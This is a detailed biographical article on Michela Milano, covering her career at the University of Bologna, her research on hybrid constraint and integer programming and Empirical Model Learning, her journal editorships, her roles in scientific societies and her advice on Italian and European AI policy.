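# Michela Milano: her career in constraint programming, Alma AI and European AI bodies

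## Education and academic posts at the University of Bologna

Michela Milano is an Italian computer scientist and a full professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bologna. She became known for combining constraint programming and operations research, which had developed in separate disciplines, to solve planning and scheduling problems. She later added machine learning to this work. She was the first director of Alma AI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, and since October 2024 she has directed the Digital Society centre at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research foundation in Trento, according to the FBK Magazine profile *Michela Milano*.

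Milano graduated from Bologna in March 1994 with a laurea in electronic engineering, on the computing track, with full marks and honours. The Italian laurea was then a single long degree, lasting five years in engineering, and corresponds roughly to a master's. ICAPS's *Invited Talks*, for a 2004 conference on automated planning, translates it that way. The subject and marks come from Milano's *Curriculum Vitae*, published by FBK, which runs to 2024. It is the fullest record of her career, but it gives the laurea's starting date as October 1998, four years after she graduated, evidently a misprint for 1988. It also lists a best-thesis prize from the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1995, which must refer to her laurea thesis, since she had only just begun her doctorate.

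Milano took her doctorate, also at Bologna, from November 1994 to April 1998, officially in electronics, computer science and telecommunications. *Michela Milano*, a speaker biography from FORUM PA, an Italian organiser of events on public administration, gives the subject as computer science and says the thesis was "on Constraint Programming". Milano mentions "thesis work on train scheduling and constraint programming". The thesis title does not appear in either account, on the university's staff page or in the ICAPS biography. Her laboratory's report series, the University of Bologna's *LIA Technical Reports*, includes a 1998 thesis by a colleague, Fabrizio Riguzzi, but hers is not among the entries for 1995 to 1998.

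Milano names Paola Mello, a specialist in logic programming who was then a professor at Ferrara, as her doctoral supervisor. In a 2025 interview for FBK Magazine, *Women and Girls in Science*, she recalled two supervisors who "taught me everything I know", without naming either. The most likely candidate for the second is Evelina Lamma, who co-wrote ten of the thirteen reports with Milano and Mello that Milano contributed to the laboratory's series between 1995 and 1998. This is a guess based on authorship, and no record confirms it.

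### Constraint programming and integer programming

Combinatorial optimization means finding the best of a finite but usually enormous number of combinations, such as timetables or delivery routes. Twenty tasks with ten possible time slots each allow 10²⁰ timetables. A computer checking a billion per second would need about three thousand years to check them all, so any useful method has to rule out most combinations without checking them individually.

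In constraint programming, the user describes the problem and leaves the solving to a general-purpose program, the solver. The description consists of variables (the decisions to make), a domain for each variable (the values it can take) and constraints (rules about which values can go together).

In a simple example, three tasks, A, B and C, need different time slots. A and B can use only slots 1 or 2, while C can use 1, 2 or 3. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, ignoring the requirement that the slots differ. But A and B will fill slots 1 and 2, so C has to take slot 3. A solver can work this out before trying any timetables, and it deletes 1 and 2 from C's domain. Specialists call this removal of impossible values propagation.

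How much propagation achieves depends on how the user states the rule. Suppose the user writes three separate constraints: A differs from B, A differs from C, and B differs from C. A solver that checks one pair at a time finds no conflict. If C takes slot 1, A and B can each still take slot 2, and checking any single pair doesn't show that they would then collide. The solver can detect the conflict only when one constraint covers all three tasks. Solvers therefore offer ready-made "global" constraints with their own propagation algorithms. Milano's tutorial slides, *Integration of Operations Research and AI Constraint-Based Techniques for Combinatorial Optimization*, list one called *alldifferent*, which does this job, and another called *cumulative*, for tasks that share a limited capacity. The title matches that of a tutorial she gave at a major AI conference in 2001.

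Propagation leaves A and B undecided in the example, so the solver has to guess. It puts A in slot 1 and propagates again, which removes slot 1 from B's options and completes the timetable. On a harder problem, a guess may leave a variable with no possible values, and the solver then undoes the guess and tries another. Search and propagation alternate, with propagation after every guess. Spending more time on reasoning at each step usually reduces the number of steps, so the solver has to balance the two.

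So far any valid timetable would do. Now suppose slots cost money. A costs 4 in slot 1 and 6 in slot 2, B costs 5 in slot 1 and 8 in slot 2, and C costs 3 in any slot. The timetable just found costs 4 + 8 + 3 = 15. A constraint solver then adds the constraint that the total must be below 15 and keeps searching. It finds the other timetable, with A in slot 2 and B in slot 1, which costs 6 + 5 + 3 = 14. It then searches for a total below 14 and finds nothing, which proves that 14 is the lowest possible cost. This works, but it is a weakness of the method. A limit on the total does little to narrow the options for any one variable until the solver has fixed most of the others, and Milano remarks in the slides that the cost constraint propagates "poorly".

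Integer programming, one of the main tools of operations research (the mathematical study of decisions and planning), starts from the cost. It accepts only linear equations and inequalities over variables that must be whole numbers. In the example, let A1 equal 1 if task A takes slot 1 and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the other pairs. The problem becomes:

- minimise 4·A1 + 6·A2 + 5·B1 + 8·B2 + 3·(C1 + C2 + C3)
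- with A1 + A2 = 1, B1 + B2 = 1 and C1 + C2 + C3 = 1, so that each task gets one slot
- and A1 + B1 + C1 ≤ 1 and A2 + B2 + C2 ≤ 1, so that no two tasks share a slot (only C can use slot 3).

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, so a task can be half in one slot and half in another. Computers can solve this easier problem, the linear relaxation, efficiently. Its lowest cost is never higher than that of the original problem, because every valid timetable is still allowed. Here the relaxation gives a cost of 14 and its solution happens to contain only whole numbers, so the solver finishes without guessing.

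Usually the answer is fractional. If a variable comes out as 4.3, the solver splits the problem in two, with the variable at most 4 in one half and at least 5 in the other, and relaxes each half again. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the solver abandons any branch whose relaxed cost is no better than that of the best whole-number solution it has found.

Constraint programming and integer programming both search a tree of partial decisions, but they do different things at each node. Constraint programming removes impossible values, mostly one constraint at a time, and accepts almost any kind of rule. Integer programming considers all its constraints and the objective together, but requires them to be linear. Milano judged constraint models more intuitive and flexible, and thought that writing a good integer program took more expertise. Hybrid optimization combines the two methods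 in one solver because their strengths are nearly complementary.

### Doctoral research

Milano began her doctoral work in constraint programming by trying to make solvers less rigid. She used constraint logic programming, in which the user writes constraints in a language based on formal logic. She criticized two limits of the commercial solvers of the time in *A meta constraint logic programming architecture for temporal reasoning*, the abstract of a talk at Brown University. They had one built-in kind of propagation, arc consistency (the pair-by-pair check described above), which users could not change to suit the problem. The solvers also could not handle qualitative statements about time, such as that one task comes before another, when the exact times were not yet set.

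Her answer was to put a second solver on top of the first. The lower solver assigns tasks to slots, while the upper one reasons about the lower one's constraints as objects. This arrangement could build strong propagation out of weak. In the timetable example, an upper level that looked at triples of tasks would find that B has no slot left if A and C take slots 1 and 2 in either order. C would again end up with slot 3, without a special algorithm for *alldifferent*. Lamma, Mello and Milano argued in one of their 1995 reports for the University of Bologna laboratory that a programmer can strengthen propagation by adding levels instead of writing a new algorithm each time. The abstract does not give the speed of such a stack of solvers.

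The other use was for qualitative relations. In a 1996 report, the same three introduced variables whose values are relations. For example, two tasks that compete for one machine can have a variable for their order, with the values "before" and "after", and propagation can remove one of these just as it removes a time slot. A 1997 report applied the idea to job-shop scheduling, the problem of ordering operations on shared machines. Milano also published with computer-vision researchers in Bologna's report series on problems whose domains are incomplete at the start. Extracting features from an image is slow, so their program acquired new ones only when the constraints required them.

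The closest of these reports to the thesis topic that Milano describes is a 1997 paper on crew rostering, though none of them is about trains. Crew rostering means arranging a given set of duties into rosters that need as few crews as possible. Its seven authors conceded that constraint logic programming, though convenient, did not match the results of operations research on such problems, and they combined the two. The paper was an early step towards the research that made her known.

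In 1996 Milano spent three months at Brown, working with Thomas Dean and Pascal Van Hentenryck on automated planning and constraint programming. The undated talk presumably belongs to that visit. In 1998 she spent four months at ILOG, a French constraint-solver company that IBM later bought. There she developed a way for a constraint solver to reason about cost, which was the weak point of constraint programming.

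### From researcher to full professor

Milano gives exact dates for every post after the doctorate:

| Dates | Post | Institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1998 – October 1999 | Postdoctoral researcher | University of Ferrara |
| November 1999 – October 2001 | Researcher | University of Bologna |
| November 2001 – March 2016 | Associate professor | University of Bologna |
| April 2016 onwards | Full professor | University of Bologna |

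Italian universities at the time had three main permanent ranks: researcher, associate professor and full professor. Promotion requires a public selection. Associate and full professors both teach and lead their own research. Full professor is the highest rank, and only full professors can become rector.

Other records support parts of this table. ICAPS listed her as an associate professor in 2004, and her University of Bologna staff page, *Michela Milano*, confirms the full professorship from April 2016. The CV is the only source for the start dates of her researcher post and associate professorship, but nothing contradicts it.

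The date Milano changed departments is not on record. She started at Bologna in DEIS, the Department of Electronics, Informatics and Systems, and her CV places her whole associate professorship there. But a FORUM PA biography, written after a 2012 conference it mentions, lists her as an associate professor at DISI, the Department of Computer Science and Engineering. She had therefore joined DISI before her promotion in April 2016, which changed only her rank.

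At Ferrara, Milano continued her doctoral research on solvers that reason about constraints and taught introductory computer science to more than 200 students. After returning to Bologna, she began working on scheduling and the overlap between constraint programming and operations research. In 2014 she was also a guest professor at ETH Zurich, working a tenth of full time. There, she and Luca Benini used constraint and integer programming to divide programs among a chip's processors while limiting power use and heat.

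Milano is in practice a professor of artificial intelligence, but the University of Bologna lists her formal discipline, under the Italian state's classification of professors, as information processing systems. By her own count, she taught 48 courses at Bologna up to the academic year 2023/24. Many of the earlier ones introduced engineering students to computing, but from 2002/03 on there was at least one AI course every year. Around 2024 she was teaching intelligent systems to about 70 students a year and the fundamentals of AI to about 200 in an international master's programme.

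By then she led a group of more than 20 people at DISI and had supervised more than 20 doctoral students. Some stayed in Bologna, including Michele Lombardi, who became an associate professor there and worked with her on bringing machine learning into optimization.

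## Research on optimization and machine learning

### Cost-based filtering

Constraint solvers of the 1990s were bad at using cost to narrow the options. Milano worked on this problem at ILOG in 1998. *Cost-Based Domain Filtering* (Focacci, Lodi and Milano, 1999) presented a remedy that borrowed from operations research. ILOG partly funded the work, and the three researchers built the method into ILOG's solver.

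Suppose the best solution found so far costs 20. The solver also solves a relaxation, an easier version of the problem with some rules dropped, and this proves that no solution costs less than 17. That doesn't help much by itself. A solution between 17 and 20 may exist, so the search has to go on. But the algorithm that solves the relaxation also produces a number for every possible choice, its reduced cost. This is the least that the choice would add to the 17. If a choice adds at least 4, every solution that includes it costs at least 21, and the solver can delete the choice without looking at any of those solutions. The general rule is to delete a value whenever

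lower bound + reduced cost ≥ cost of the best known solution.

An addition of 3 would also have been enough, since the solver accepts only solutions with an objective value below 20. In the earlier three-task example, the first timetable had an objective value of 15, and the relaxation gives 14. Putting A in slot 1 and B in slot 2 adds 1, so the solver can delete one of those two assignments. Propagation then leads directly to the timetable with an objective value of 14.

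Operations researchers already used this test, which they call variable fixing. In their programs, a deletion usually helped only when the computer solved the next relaxation, while in a constraint solver it can set off propagation in every other constraint that shares the variable. Focacci and colleagues also put the relaxation inside the global constraint, so a user who writes *alldifferent* with costs attached gets the filtering without designing a relaxation. The relaxation in this case is the assignment problem, which is to match tasks to slots, one each, at the lowest total cost. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, solves it quickly and produces the reduced costs with no extra work.

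They tested the idea on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once. On six instances with 17 to 29 cities, an ordinary constraint program could not prove any tour optimal within 30 minutes. The new program found and proved an optimal tour for all six, and the slowest took 15.4 seconds. With the lower bound but without the deletion rule, that instance took 135.7 seconds, so the rule made the program about nine times faster. The ordinary program could solve the three school-timetabling problems they tested, and on the hardest the new one cut the time only from 11.2 seconds to 4.0. A stronger version of the rule deleted more values on that problem but needed 6.1 seconds, because the extra reasoning took more time than it saved.

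Focacci, Lodi and Milano acknowledged that specialised operations research programs were still far ahead on the plain travelling salesman problem. They argued that their method was useful because practical problems come with extra rules, such as delivery windows, which a constraint solver can easily handle. Three years later, in 2002, they published a journal version, *Optimization-oriented global constraints*.

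### The CPAIOR meetings

The first workshop on bringing methods from AI and operations research into constraint programming took place in Ferrara on 25 and 26 February 1999, according to a reference in *Constraint Programming and Operations Research* (Gendreau). Milano was then a postdoctoral researcher in the city. According to her FORUM PA biography, she organized the workshop and was one of the founders of the community that grew around it. The claim that she was a founder relies on that biography, which she probably supplied herself, but it is consistent with her post at Ferrara.

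The workshops became a full conference, now called CPAIOR, in 2004. *Integration of Constraint Programming, Artificial Intelligence, and Operations Research (CPAIOR)*, its entry in the computer science publication database dblp, lists the 2024 meeting in Uppsala as the 21st. Milano was programme chair in Prague in 2005 and in Bologna in 2010. Her University of Bologna publication list includes the 2005 proceedings, which she edited with R. Barták, and *Constraint and Integer Programming*, a 2004 book she edited. She wrote the book's opening chapter with M. Trick and another chapter, on relaxations, with Focacci and Lodi.

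### Scheduling programs on multiprocessor chips

Chips with several processors were a demanding practical test for hybrid optimization. Engineers must decide which processor runs each task, and in what order. A phone that encodes speech repeats the same few tasks, so it is worth finding the best arrangement once, when the system is designed. In *Allocation and scheduling for MPSoCs via Decomposition and No.Good Generation*, Benini, Bertozzi, Milano and colleagues (2005) used integer programming to assign tasks to processors and constraint programming to schedule them. They reported that this was orders of magnitude faster than either method alone.

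Milano and several of the same researchers later extended the method to processors that can run at different speeds. A slower processor uses less energy but may miss a deadline. Ruggiero, Bertozzi and colleagues (2009), in *Reducing the Abstraction and Optimality Gaps in the Allocation and Scheduling*, looked for the arrangement that meets every deadline with the least energy:

1. The integer programming solver picks a processor and a speed for each task, at the lowest energy it can find, without working out the detailed timing.
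2. The constraint solver looks for a schedule that fits this assignment.
3. If no schedule exists, the first solver receives a new constraint that forbids the assignment. If one exists, the program records its total energy, including the energy for switching speeds, and the first solver has to look for something cheaper.
4. When the first solver can find no assignment that might be cheaper, the best recorded solution is optimal.

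This is a version of logic-based Benders decomposition, a method from operations research. Integer programming handles the energy use well because it is mostly a sum of separate amounts. Constraint programming handles the timing, for which an integer program would need a variable for every activity at every time step. The researchers also gave the integer programming solver a rough version of the timing rule, that the total running time of the tasks on one processor may not exceed the deadline. Without it, that solver would tend to put every task on the same processor, and the constraint solver would keep rejecting the result.

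The method found a provably optimal solution within four minutes for all 280 test problems in which the tasks form a pipeline. Half the problems needed only one round between the solvers, and almost 90% needed at most five. Tasks with more complicated dependencies sometimes took much longer. To compare the hybrid with pure constraint programming and pure integer programming, Ruggiero and colleagues relied on earlier tests of a simpler problem that ignored energy. In those tests, the hybrid solved every instance within 15 minutes, while the pure methods found the optimum only for very small ones.

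Their comparison with a genetic algorithm is more informative because engineers do use such methods. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, but it cannot prove that a solution is optimal. On 70 problems with 10 to 20 tasks, it never found the optimum. In 70% of cases its energy use was within 5% of the optimum, which may be good enough for many products, but in 10% the gap was very large, up to 44%. The difference was clearest under tight deadlines. In one problem the genetic algorithm found no solution for deadlines below 3 milliseconds, while the exact method found one down to about 2.1. The researchers adapted the genetic algorithm themselves but gave it a similar amount of computing time.

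They also ran the solutions to 200 problems on a detailed simulator of the chip. Simulated energy use differed from the solver's figure by 4.8% on average. The solutions were therefore optimal for a model close to the simulated chip, though they did not check them on physical hardware.

### Empirical Model Learning

The chip method works because engineers can specify how much time and energy each task needs. Heat is much harder to specify because a processor's temperature depends on its own work, its neighbours' work, the room temperature, and controllers that slow the processor down when it gets too hot. A simulator can reproduce all this, but it is too slow to run for every assignment a solver considers.

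Milano, Michele Lombardi and Andrea Bartolini developed Empirical Model Learning (EML) for such cases. They run the simulator on a sample of cases, or observe the real system, and train a machine-learning model to imitate the results. They then place the trained model inside the optimization problem as a constraint. In slightly simplified notation from the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), the problem is to

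- minimise f(x, z)
- subject to z = h(x)
- and to ordinary constraints on x and z.

Here x stands for the decisions, z for the quantities that follow from them, and h for the learned model. On the chip, x is the assignment of tasks to processors and z is how efficiently each processor runs.

*Empirical Model Learning* (Bonfietti and Bridi, 2019) uses a simpler example, in which an orange seller wants to set the best price. The seller tries some prices and records the sales, and a neural network learns to predict sales from price. Here x is the price, z the predicted sales, and f is minus price times sales, so minimising f maximises revenue. The solver can pick a price the seller never tried. Bonfietti and Bridi were presenting EML to industry for MindIT, a university spin-off that Milano co-founded, according to an undated University of Bologna biography. They warned that the method needs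 a good dataset and some effort to perform well.

A solver could use the learned model only to score the complete solutions it proposes. EML also uses the model to narrow the search. Milano (2022), in *Merging Optimization and Machine Learning*, describes this as working "forward and backward", so that a solver given a temperature limit rules out combinations of tasks that would exceed it before trying them.

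To do this, the solver has to reason about the inside of the model. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. In the constraint programming version of EML, every neuron becomes a global constraint. Take a neuron with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output max(0, 2a + 3b − 1). The solver can work out that the output lies between 0 and 4. If a limit elsewhere in the problem caps the output at 1, then 2a + 3b can be at most 2, so b cannot exceed 2/3. The solver removes the higher values of b and passes this new limit on to the neurons that feed this one.

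However, reasoning about one neuron at a time loses information. If one neuron outputs a and another outputs 1 − a, their sum is always 1, but their separate ranges allow anything from 0 to 2. This imprecision accumulates from layer to layer, so in a big network the solver may delete very little. Integer programming is an alternative for networks whose neurons use max(0, s). This function has two straight pieces, so the program needs only one extra yes-or-no variable per neuron to choose between them. But Milano notes that the linear relaxation of such a network becomes exponentially weaker with depth, and describes large models as an unsolved difficulty.

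Decision trees are easier to translate because they already consist of rules. One path through a tree might be "if A and B are both above 20 and C is 0, the answer is 1", and the solver can take each path as a constraint. A stronger encoding cuts A and B into intervals at the tree's thresholds, then lists every permitted combination of intervals and answers in a table. Lombardi and Milano (2018) explain in *Boosting Combinatorial Problem Modeling with Machine Learning* that this takes more computing time but lets the solver rule out many more values.

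### The heat experiment

In 2012, a group including Bartolini, Lombardi, Milano and Luca Benini tested EML on a simulation of an experimental 48-core Intel chip in *Optimization and Controlled Systems*. They simulated the chip because Intel had not yet fully implemented the heat controls they wanted to study. In the simulation, a controller slows any core that passes 80°C and restores its speed once it cools below 78°C. The task was to assign 240 jobs, five per core, to maximize the efficiency of the least efficient core. A core at 80% efficiency does 80% of the work it would do if the controller never slowed it.

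They trained a small neural network for each core on 2,600 random examples. Each network's inputs were the room temperature, a measure of how computation-heavy the core's own jobs were, and the same measure for its four neighbours. On another 1,000 random examples, the average error was below 5% for every core. With all 48 networks included, the optimization problem had more than 12,000 constraints. It was too large to search completely, so the solver started from a reasonable assignment and spent 60 seconds improving parts of it.

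For comparison, the researchers ran the same search without the networks, spreading the hot jobs as evenly as they could, and also assigned jobs at random. The table shows average results over ten sets of jobs in each group.

| Predicted efficiency of the worst core | With the networks | Without the networks | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% computation-heavy jobs | 87.7% | 78.2% | 28.3% |
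| 85% computation-heavy jobs | 77.9% | 41.3% | 24.3% |

These apparently large gains are the networks' own predictions. The solver searched for assignments that scored well on the networks, and the comparison used the same networks for scoring, so it favours EML. Bartolini and colleagues argued that the gain for the first group was real because it was about twice the average prediction error. They put that gain at 6–8%, although their results show a difference of more than nine percentage points. For the second group, they expected a smaller gain in the simulator than the networks predicted.

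The argument from average error is weaker than it seems, because the group measured the error on random examples and an optimizer does not choose at random. If a network rates a few bad assignments far too highly, the solver will find exactly those. The group noticed signs of this in preliminary tests, where the search seemed to drift towards assignments that the networks predicted poorly. The experiment shows that a solver can handle 48 networks at once and find assignments they rate highly, but it does not show how much cooler or faster the chip would have run.

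Lombardi, Milano and Bartolini give the fullest account of the method in *Empirical decision model learning* (2017). They used decision trees as well as neural networks, tried four kinds of optimization method on the same heat problem, and compared the results with those from models hand-written by experts. They judge a learned model by whether it is accurate enough and whether a solver can use it well. These standards can conflict. Milano points out that a complex model may be more accurate but harder to reason about, while a simple one can lead the solver to a solution that only looks good.

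### Correcting the model and teaching it rules

One remedy is to test the solver's answer and retrain the model on the result. Milano illustrates this with programs that store numbers in fewer bits, which saves resources but adds rounding error. The solver looks for the smallest total number of bits that keeps the predicted error under a target, and the program then runs with those settings. If the actual error is too high, the model is retrained with that result included, and the solver searches again with those settings excluded.

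This loop catches settings that the model rates too highly, provided that running the real program doesn't take too much computation. It is much less effective against the opposite mistake. If the model wrongly predicts a large error for a good setting, the solver rejects it untested, and the prediction may never be corrected. The final answer meets the target, but a better one may exist.

Another remedy is to build expert knowledge into the training. In the same example, storing a number with more bits should not make the result less accurate, but a network trained only on data may still predict that it does, particularly where examples are scarce. Milano and her colleagues added a penalty to the training objective whenever the network's predictions for a pair of settings break this rule. They can create such pairs without running the program, because the bit counts show which setting is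 more precise. They also gave the network extra inputs that describe how the program's variables depend on one another. The penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, so it is weaker than the constraints in the optimization problem itself, which every solution must satisfy.

In 2022, Milano also worked with Lombardi and two other colleagues on epidemic forecasting, combining a neural network with standard equations for disease spread. They planned to use such forecasts in an optimizer that chooses public-health measures by weighing infections against social and economic costs. The weakness of EML would matter a lot in this setting, because nobody can try out a bad set of restrictions just to improve the training data.

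### Authorship and publication counts

All these papers have several authors. Milano's name on one is good evidence that she took part in the work, but it doesn't show who had the idea, proved the result or wrote the code. The order of names doesn't show this either, since Focacci, Lodi and Milano are listed alphabetically, as are the four names on the 2005 chip paper. It is reasonable to guess that Benini and Bartolini brought most of the knowledge of chips and Milano and Lombardi most of the optimization, but the papers on filtering and on heat do not list each author's contribution.

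Milano is the only person who co-wrote the work on cost-based filtering, chip scheduling and EML, and all of it brings outside methods into a solver, so the common direction was probably largely hers. She and Paola Mello had also supervised Lombardi's doctoral thesis, *Hybrid Methods for Resource Allocation and Scheduling Problems* (2008). But some of the technical progress on EML came without her. The project page, *Empirical Model Learning*, lists two papers by Lombardi and Stefano Gualandi, from 2013 and 2016, on stronger reasoning about neural networks in constraint solvers.

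Counts of Milano's publications vary with the age of the biography. The count is more than 120 papers in the FORUM PA biography, which predates her 2016 promotion, more than 160 in the University of Bologna biography that mentions MindIT, and more than 170 on her University of Bologna staff page. All three counts are rounded and undated. For the 2017 paper on EML, the university's research catalogue records 87 citations in Scopus and 72 in Web of Science, which cover different sets of journals.

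## Journals, scientific societies, government advice and honours

Milano brought together operations research and constraint programming, and has edited journals in both fields. She edited the *INFORMS Journal on Computing*, which belongs to the main American operations research society, and *Constraints*, the constraint programming field's own journal. She later moved to *ACM Computing Surveys*, which covers all of computing. The dates below come from her CV, except for her first year as editor-in-chief of *Constraints* and her last year at *ACM Computing Surveys*, which come from other records.

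| Journal | Post | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *INFORMS Journal on Computing* | Associate editor | 2003–2009 |
| *INFORMS Journal on Computing* | Area editor | 2009–2019 |
| *Constraints* | Editorial board member | 2006–2015 |
| *Constraints* | Editor-in-chief | 2015–2020 |
| *ACM Computing Surveys* | Associate editor | 2019–2022 |
| *ACM Computing Surveys* | Senior associate editor | 2022–2024 |
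| *ACM Computing Surveys* | Co-editor-in-chief | 2024 – probably June 2025 |
| *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* | Editorial board member | 2020–2024 |

An associate editor usually handles individual papers, choosing the reviewers and recommending a decision. An area editor oversees all the papers on one subject, and an editor-in-chief runs the journal. Milano's area at the INFORMS journal was "Logic, Constraint and Optimization", according to the announcement of her appointment in Trento (FBK, 2024). Her older FORUM PA biography also lists her as an area editor there, and as an area editor of *Constraint Programming Letters*, a role missing from her CV.

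### Editor-in-chief of *Constraints*

The CV dates the start of this editorship to 2016, a year late. In *Report from the Editor in Chief, year 2015*, Milano (2017) told the journal's boards and the constraint programming community that her term had begun on 1 January 2015. The report is better evidence than the CV because she wrote it while she was editor and published it in the journal.

Only her CV gives 2020 as the end of her term as editor-in-chief of *Constraints*. Springer's page for the journal lists Mark Wallace in the role and includes download figures for 2023, so the handover had taken place by about 2024. Wallace is probably her direct successor, though the page doesn't give his start date. The two had worked together on a 2006 survey of operations research methods in constraint programming.

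The University of Bologna staff page still lists the editorship as current, but she has left the journal. It lists her EurAI office, which ended around the turn of 2021, as past, so someone apparently revised the page after she left the journal and missed the editorship.

Milano reports that *Constraints* rose in the citation rankings during her term. These rankings divide the journals in each subject into four equal groups, or quartiles, and the journal went from the third quartile in artificial intelligence and the fourth in discrete mathematics to the second in every category. It is hard to know how much of this was her doing, because a specialist journal publishes few papers and a handful of highly cited ones can change its ranking considerably.

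### Who edited *ACM Computing Surveys*

In 2024 and 2025, three institutions each announced that one of their own people was editor-in-chief of *ACM Computing Surveys*, the survey journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The Swiss university EPFL announced David Atienza's appointment on 12 April 2024 in *David Atienza appointed ACM CSUR Editor in Chief*. FBK described Milano as editor-in-chief that October. The University of Florida's Nelms Institute announced My T. Thai's appointment in *Dr. My T. Thai Appointed Editor-in-Chief of ACM Computing Surveys Journal*.

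These claims are compatible if the journal has two editors-in-chief at a time, as it certainly has since 2025. In a news item on its *View on Demand* page, ACM welcomed Thai and Hanghang Tong as co-editors-in-chief from 1 July 2025. The Florida notice doesn't mention Tong, so the fact that EPFL doesn't mention Milano is weak evidence that Atienza held the post alone.

For the period before that, the most useful evidence is Milano's CV, which lists her as "Co-Editor" in chief from 2024. She almost certainly shared the post with Atienza, who was appointed the same year and is the only known candidate. Her promotion is also plausible because she had already spent five years in the journal's two lower ranks. But no announcement names the pair together, and the end of her term is inferred from the date Thai and Tong took over.

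ACM's *Journals and Magazines EiCs* lists Albert Zomaya as editor for 2019 to 2022 and Thai and Tong for 2025 to 2028, but nobody for the years between. Atienza is missing as well as Milano, so her absence is only weak evidence that she was not an editor.

*ACM Computing Surveys* was the more visible of her two editorships. Its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations a recent article receives in a year, was 23.8 for 2023, according to Milano, while that of *Constraints* was 1.6 for 2022. *ACM Computing Surveys* publishes surveys and tutorials, which researchers in many fields cite as background, and *Constraints* serves a small specialist community, so the gap is little evidence of a difference in the quality of their papers.

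### Deputy president of EurAI

Milano was deputy president of EurAI, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, a federation of national AI societies (25 by her count). She was never its president. EurAI's list of former presidents, which goes back to 1982, does not include her. It lists Barry O'Sullivan for 2018 to 2020 and Carles Sierra for 2020 to 2024.

Her title varies between sources, which makes the mistake easier to make. FBK calls her a former vice president, but her title is "deputy president" in her CV and according to the University of Bologna. Both titles almost certainly refer to the same office, since EurAI's more recent board has a vice-president and no deputy president.

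The CV dates the office from 19 July 2018 to 11 January 2021. The start date is plausible because it was the last day of a conference in Stockholm that included ECAI, EurAI's biennial meeting, as EurAI (2019) recorded in its bulletin. The end date is harder to explain, because EurAI's *Board Composition* lists the members elected in September 2020, four months earlier, with Sierra as president and without Milano. She may have stayed on until a formal handover in January.

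She had probably joined the EurAI board before she became deputy president in July 2018. An undated biography from Bologna Business School describes her as a full professor and a EurAI board member. It must have been written after her promotion in April 2016, and probably before July 2018, since she would otherwise have used the higher title. She also writes in her CV that "during my term" she contributed to a document on the European AI landscape released on 18 April 2018.

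The president and deputy president represent EurAI in European and international policy discussions. In that role, Milano helped write a research agenda for a partnership between the European Commission and industry on AI, data and robotics. EurAI and four other organisations produced the agenda, which came out in September 2020.

In 2019 Milano was also the contact for EurAI's annual dissertation award, which gives a certificate and €1,500 for a doctoral thesis defended at a European university. Supervisors nominate the candidates, with letters from two referees. One member of the later board is listed as responsible for the award, so it was probably part of her board work too.

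### AAAI, the constraint programming association and the Italian society

Milano's offices in three other societies are well attested but undated. Her CV omits all three, although it gives exact days for EurAI.

She sat on the executive council of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest American society in the field. The business school biography lists her as a current councillor, probably between 2016 and 2018, and by 2022 a conference biography listed her as a former one. The first biography also lists her on the executive committee of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AI*IA), which FBK calls its board of directors. For a time, then, she held office in the Italian, European and American societies at once while editing *Constraints*.

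The third society is the Association for Constraint Programming (ACP). Bofill (2026) explains in *Call for Election Statements for the ACP Executive Committee* that the committee picks the venue and chairs of the field's annual conference, supports a summer school and a doctoral programme, and reinvests any surplus from the conferences. The University of Bologna lists Milano as a past member of the committee. She was not on the seven-person committee that took office in January 2011, whose members Lee (2010) announced in *ANN* after the 2010 election.

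Milano ran the doctoral programme of the annual constraint programming conference from 2003 to 2005, organised the first international school on constraint programming in 2005, and chaired the conference programme in 2012. In 2018 the association gave her its Distinguished Service award. According to *ACP call for award nominations 2026* (Bofill, 2026), the award is for established members who have made exceptional contributions to the community. It is separate from the association's research awards.

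### Expert groups on Italian and European policy

Milano has advised Italian ministries on AI and research policy since 2019. Her CV lists four appointments:

| Year | Task | Ministry | Her part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Proposals for an Italian AI strategy | Economic Development | One of 30 experts |
| 2020 | National Research Plan 2021–2027 | University and Research | Member of the AI expert group |
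| 2021 | Strategic Programme on Artificial Intelligence 2022–2024 | University and Research, Economic Development, Digital Transition | One of nine experts |
| 2019 or 2020 onwards | Horizon Europe, Cluster 4 | University and Research | One of three main experts in the Italian delegation |

FBK dates her work on the national strategy to 2019 and 2022, but the second group did its work in 2021, and the programme started in 2022. The 2021 group was less than a third the size of the 2019 group, so she probably had more influence on its text. Since groups produced both documents, her membership is not evidence that she proposed or agreed with any particular measure.

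Milano's Horizon Europe appointment is ongoing, and FBK still described her as a member in October 2024. Horizon Europe is the European Union's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027, and Cluster 4 covers digital technology, industry and space. The European Commission drafts a list of research topics, each with a budget, and negotiates it with delegations from the member states. Milano reads the drafts, collects the views of Italian researchers and companies, and reports back to the Commission. She is one of three main Italian experts, with Fosca Giannotti and Erasmo Carrera. Her CV gives both 2019 and April 2020 as the start of the appointment. Either is possible, since the Commission was preparing the programme in both years.

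In 2020 she edited a research agenda for AI4EU, a project to build a shared European platform for AI tools. In 2022 she joined the editorial group for a roadmap on trustworthy AI by TAILOR, a European research network.

### What she said about AI strategy

Two of Milano's talks from these years were about policy, and both mainly explained official plans to outsiders. She gave the first as EurAI's deputy president. Her slides, titled *European AI Strategy*, are on the website of the Italian chamber of commerce in Canada. They quote Ursula von der Leyen, as Commission president, promising AI legislation within 100 days of taking office, so they date from the second half of 2019 or soon after.

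The slides set out the strategy the Commission published in April 2018, which aimed to strengthen Europe's technology and industry, prepare for social and economic change, and create an ethical and legal framework. In a later plan agreed with the member states, the Commission asked each country to have its own AI strategy by mid-2019. Italy's group of 30 was working on one that year.

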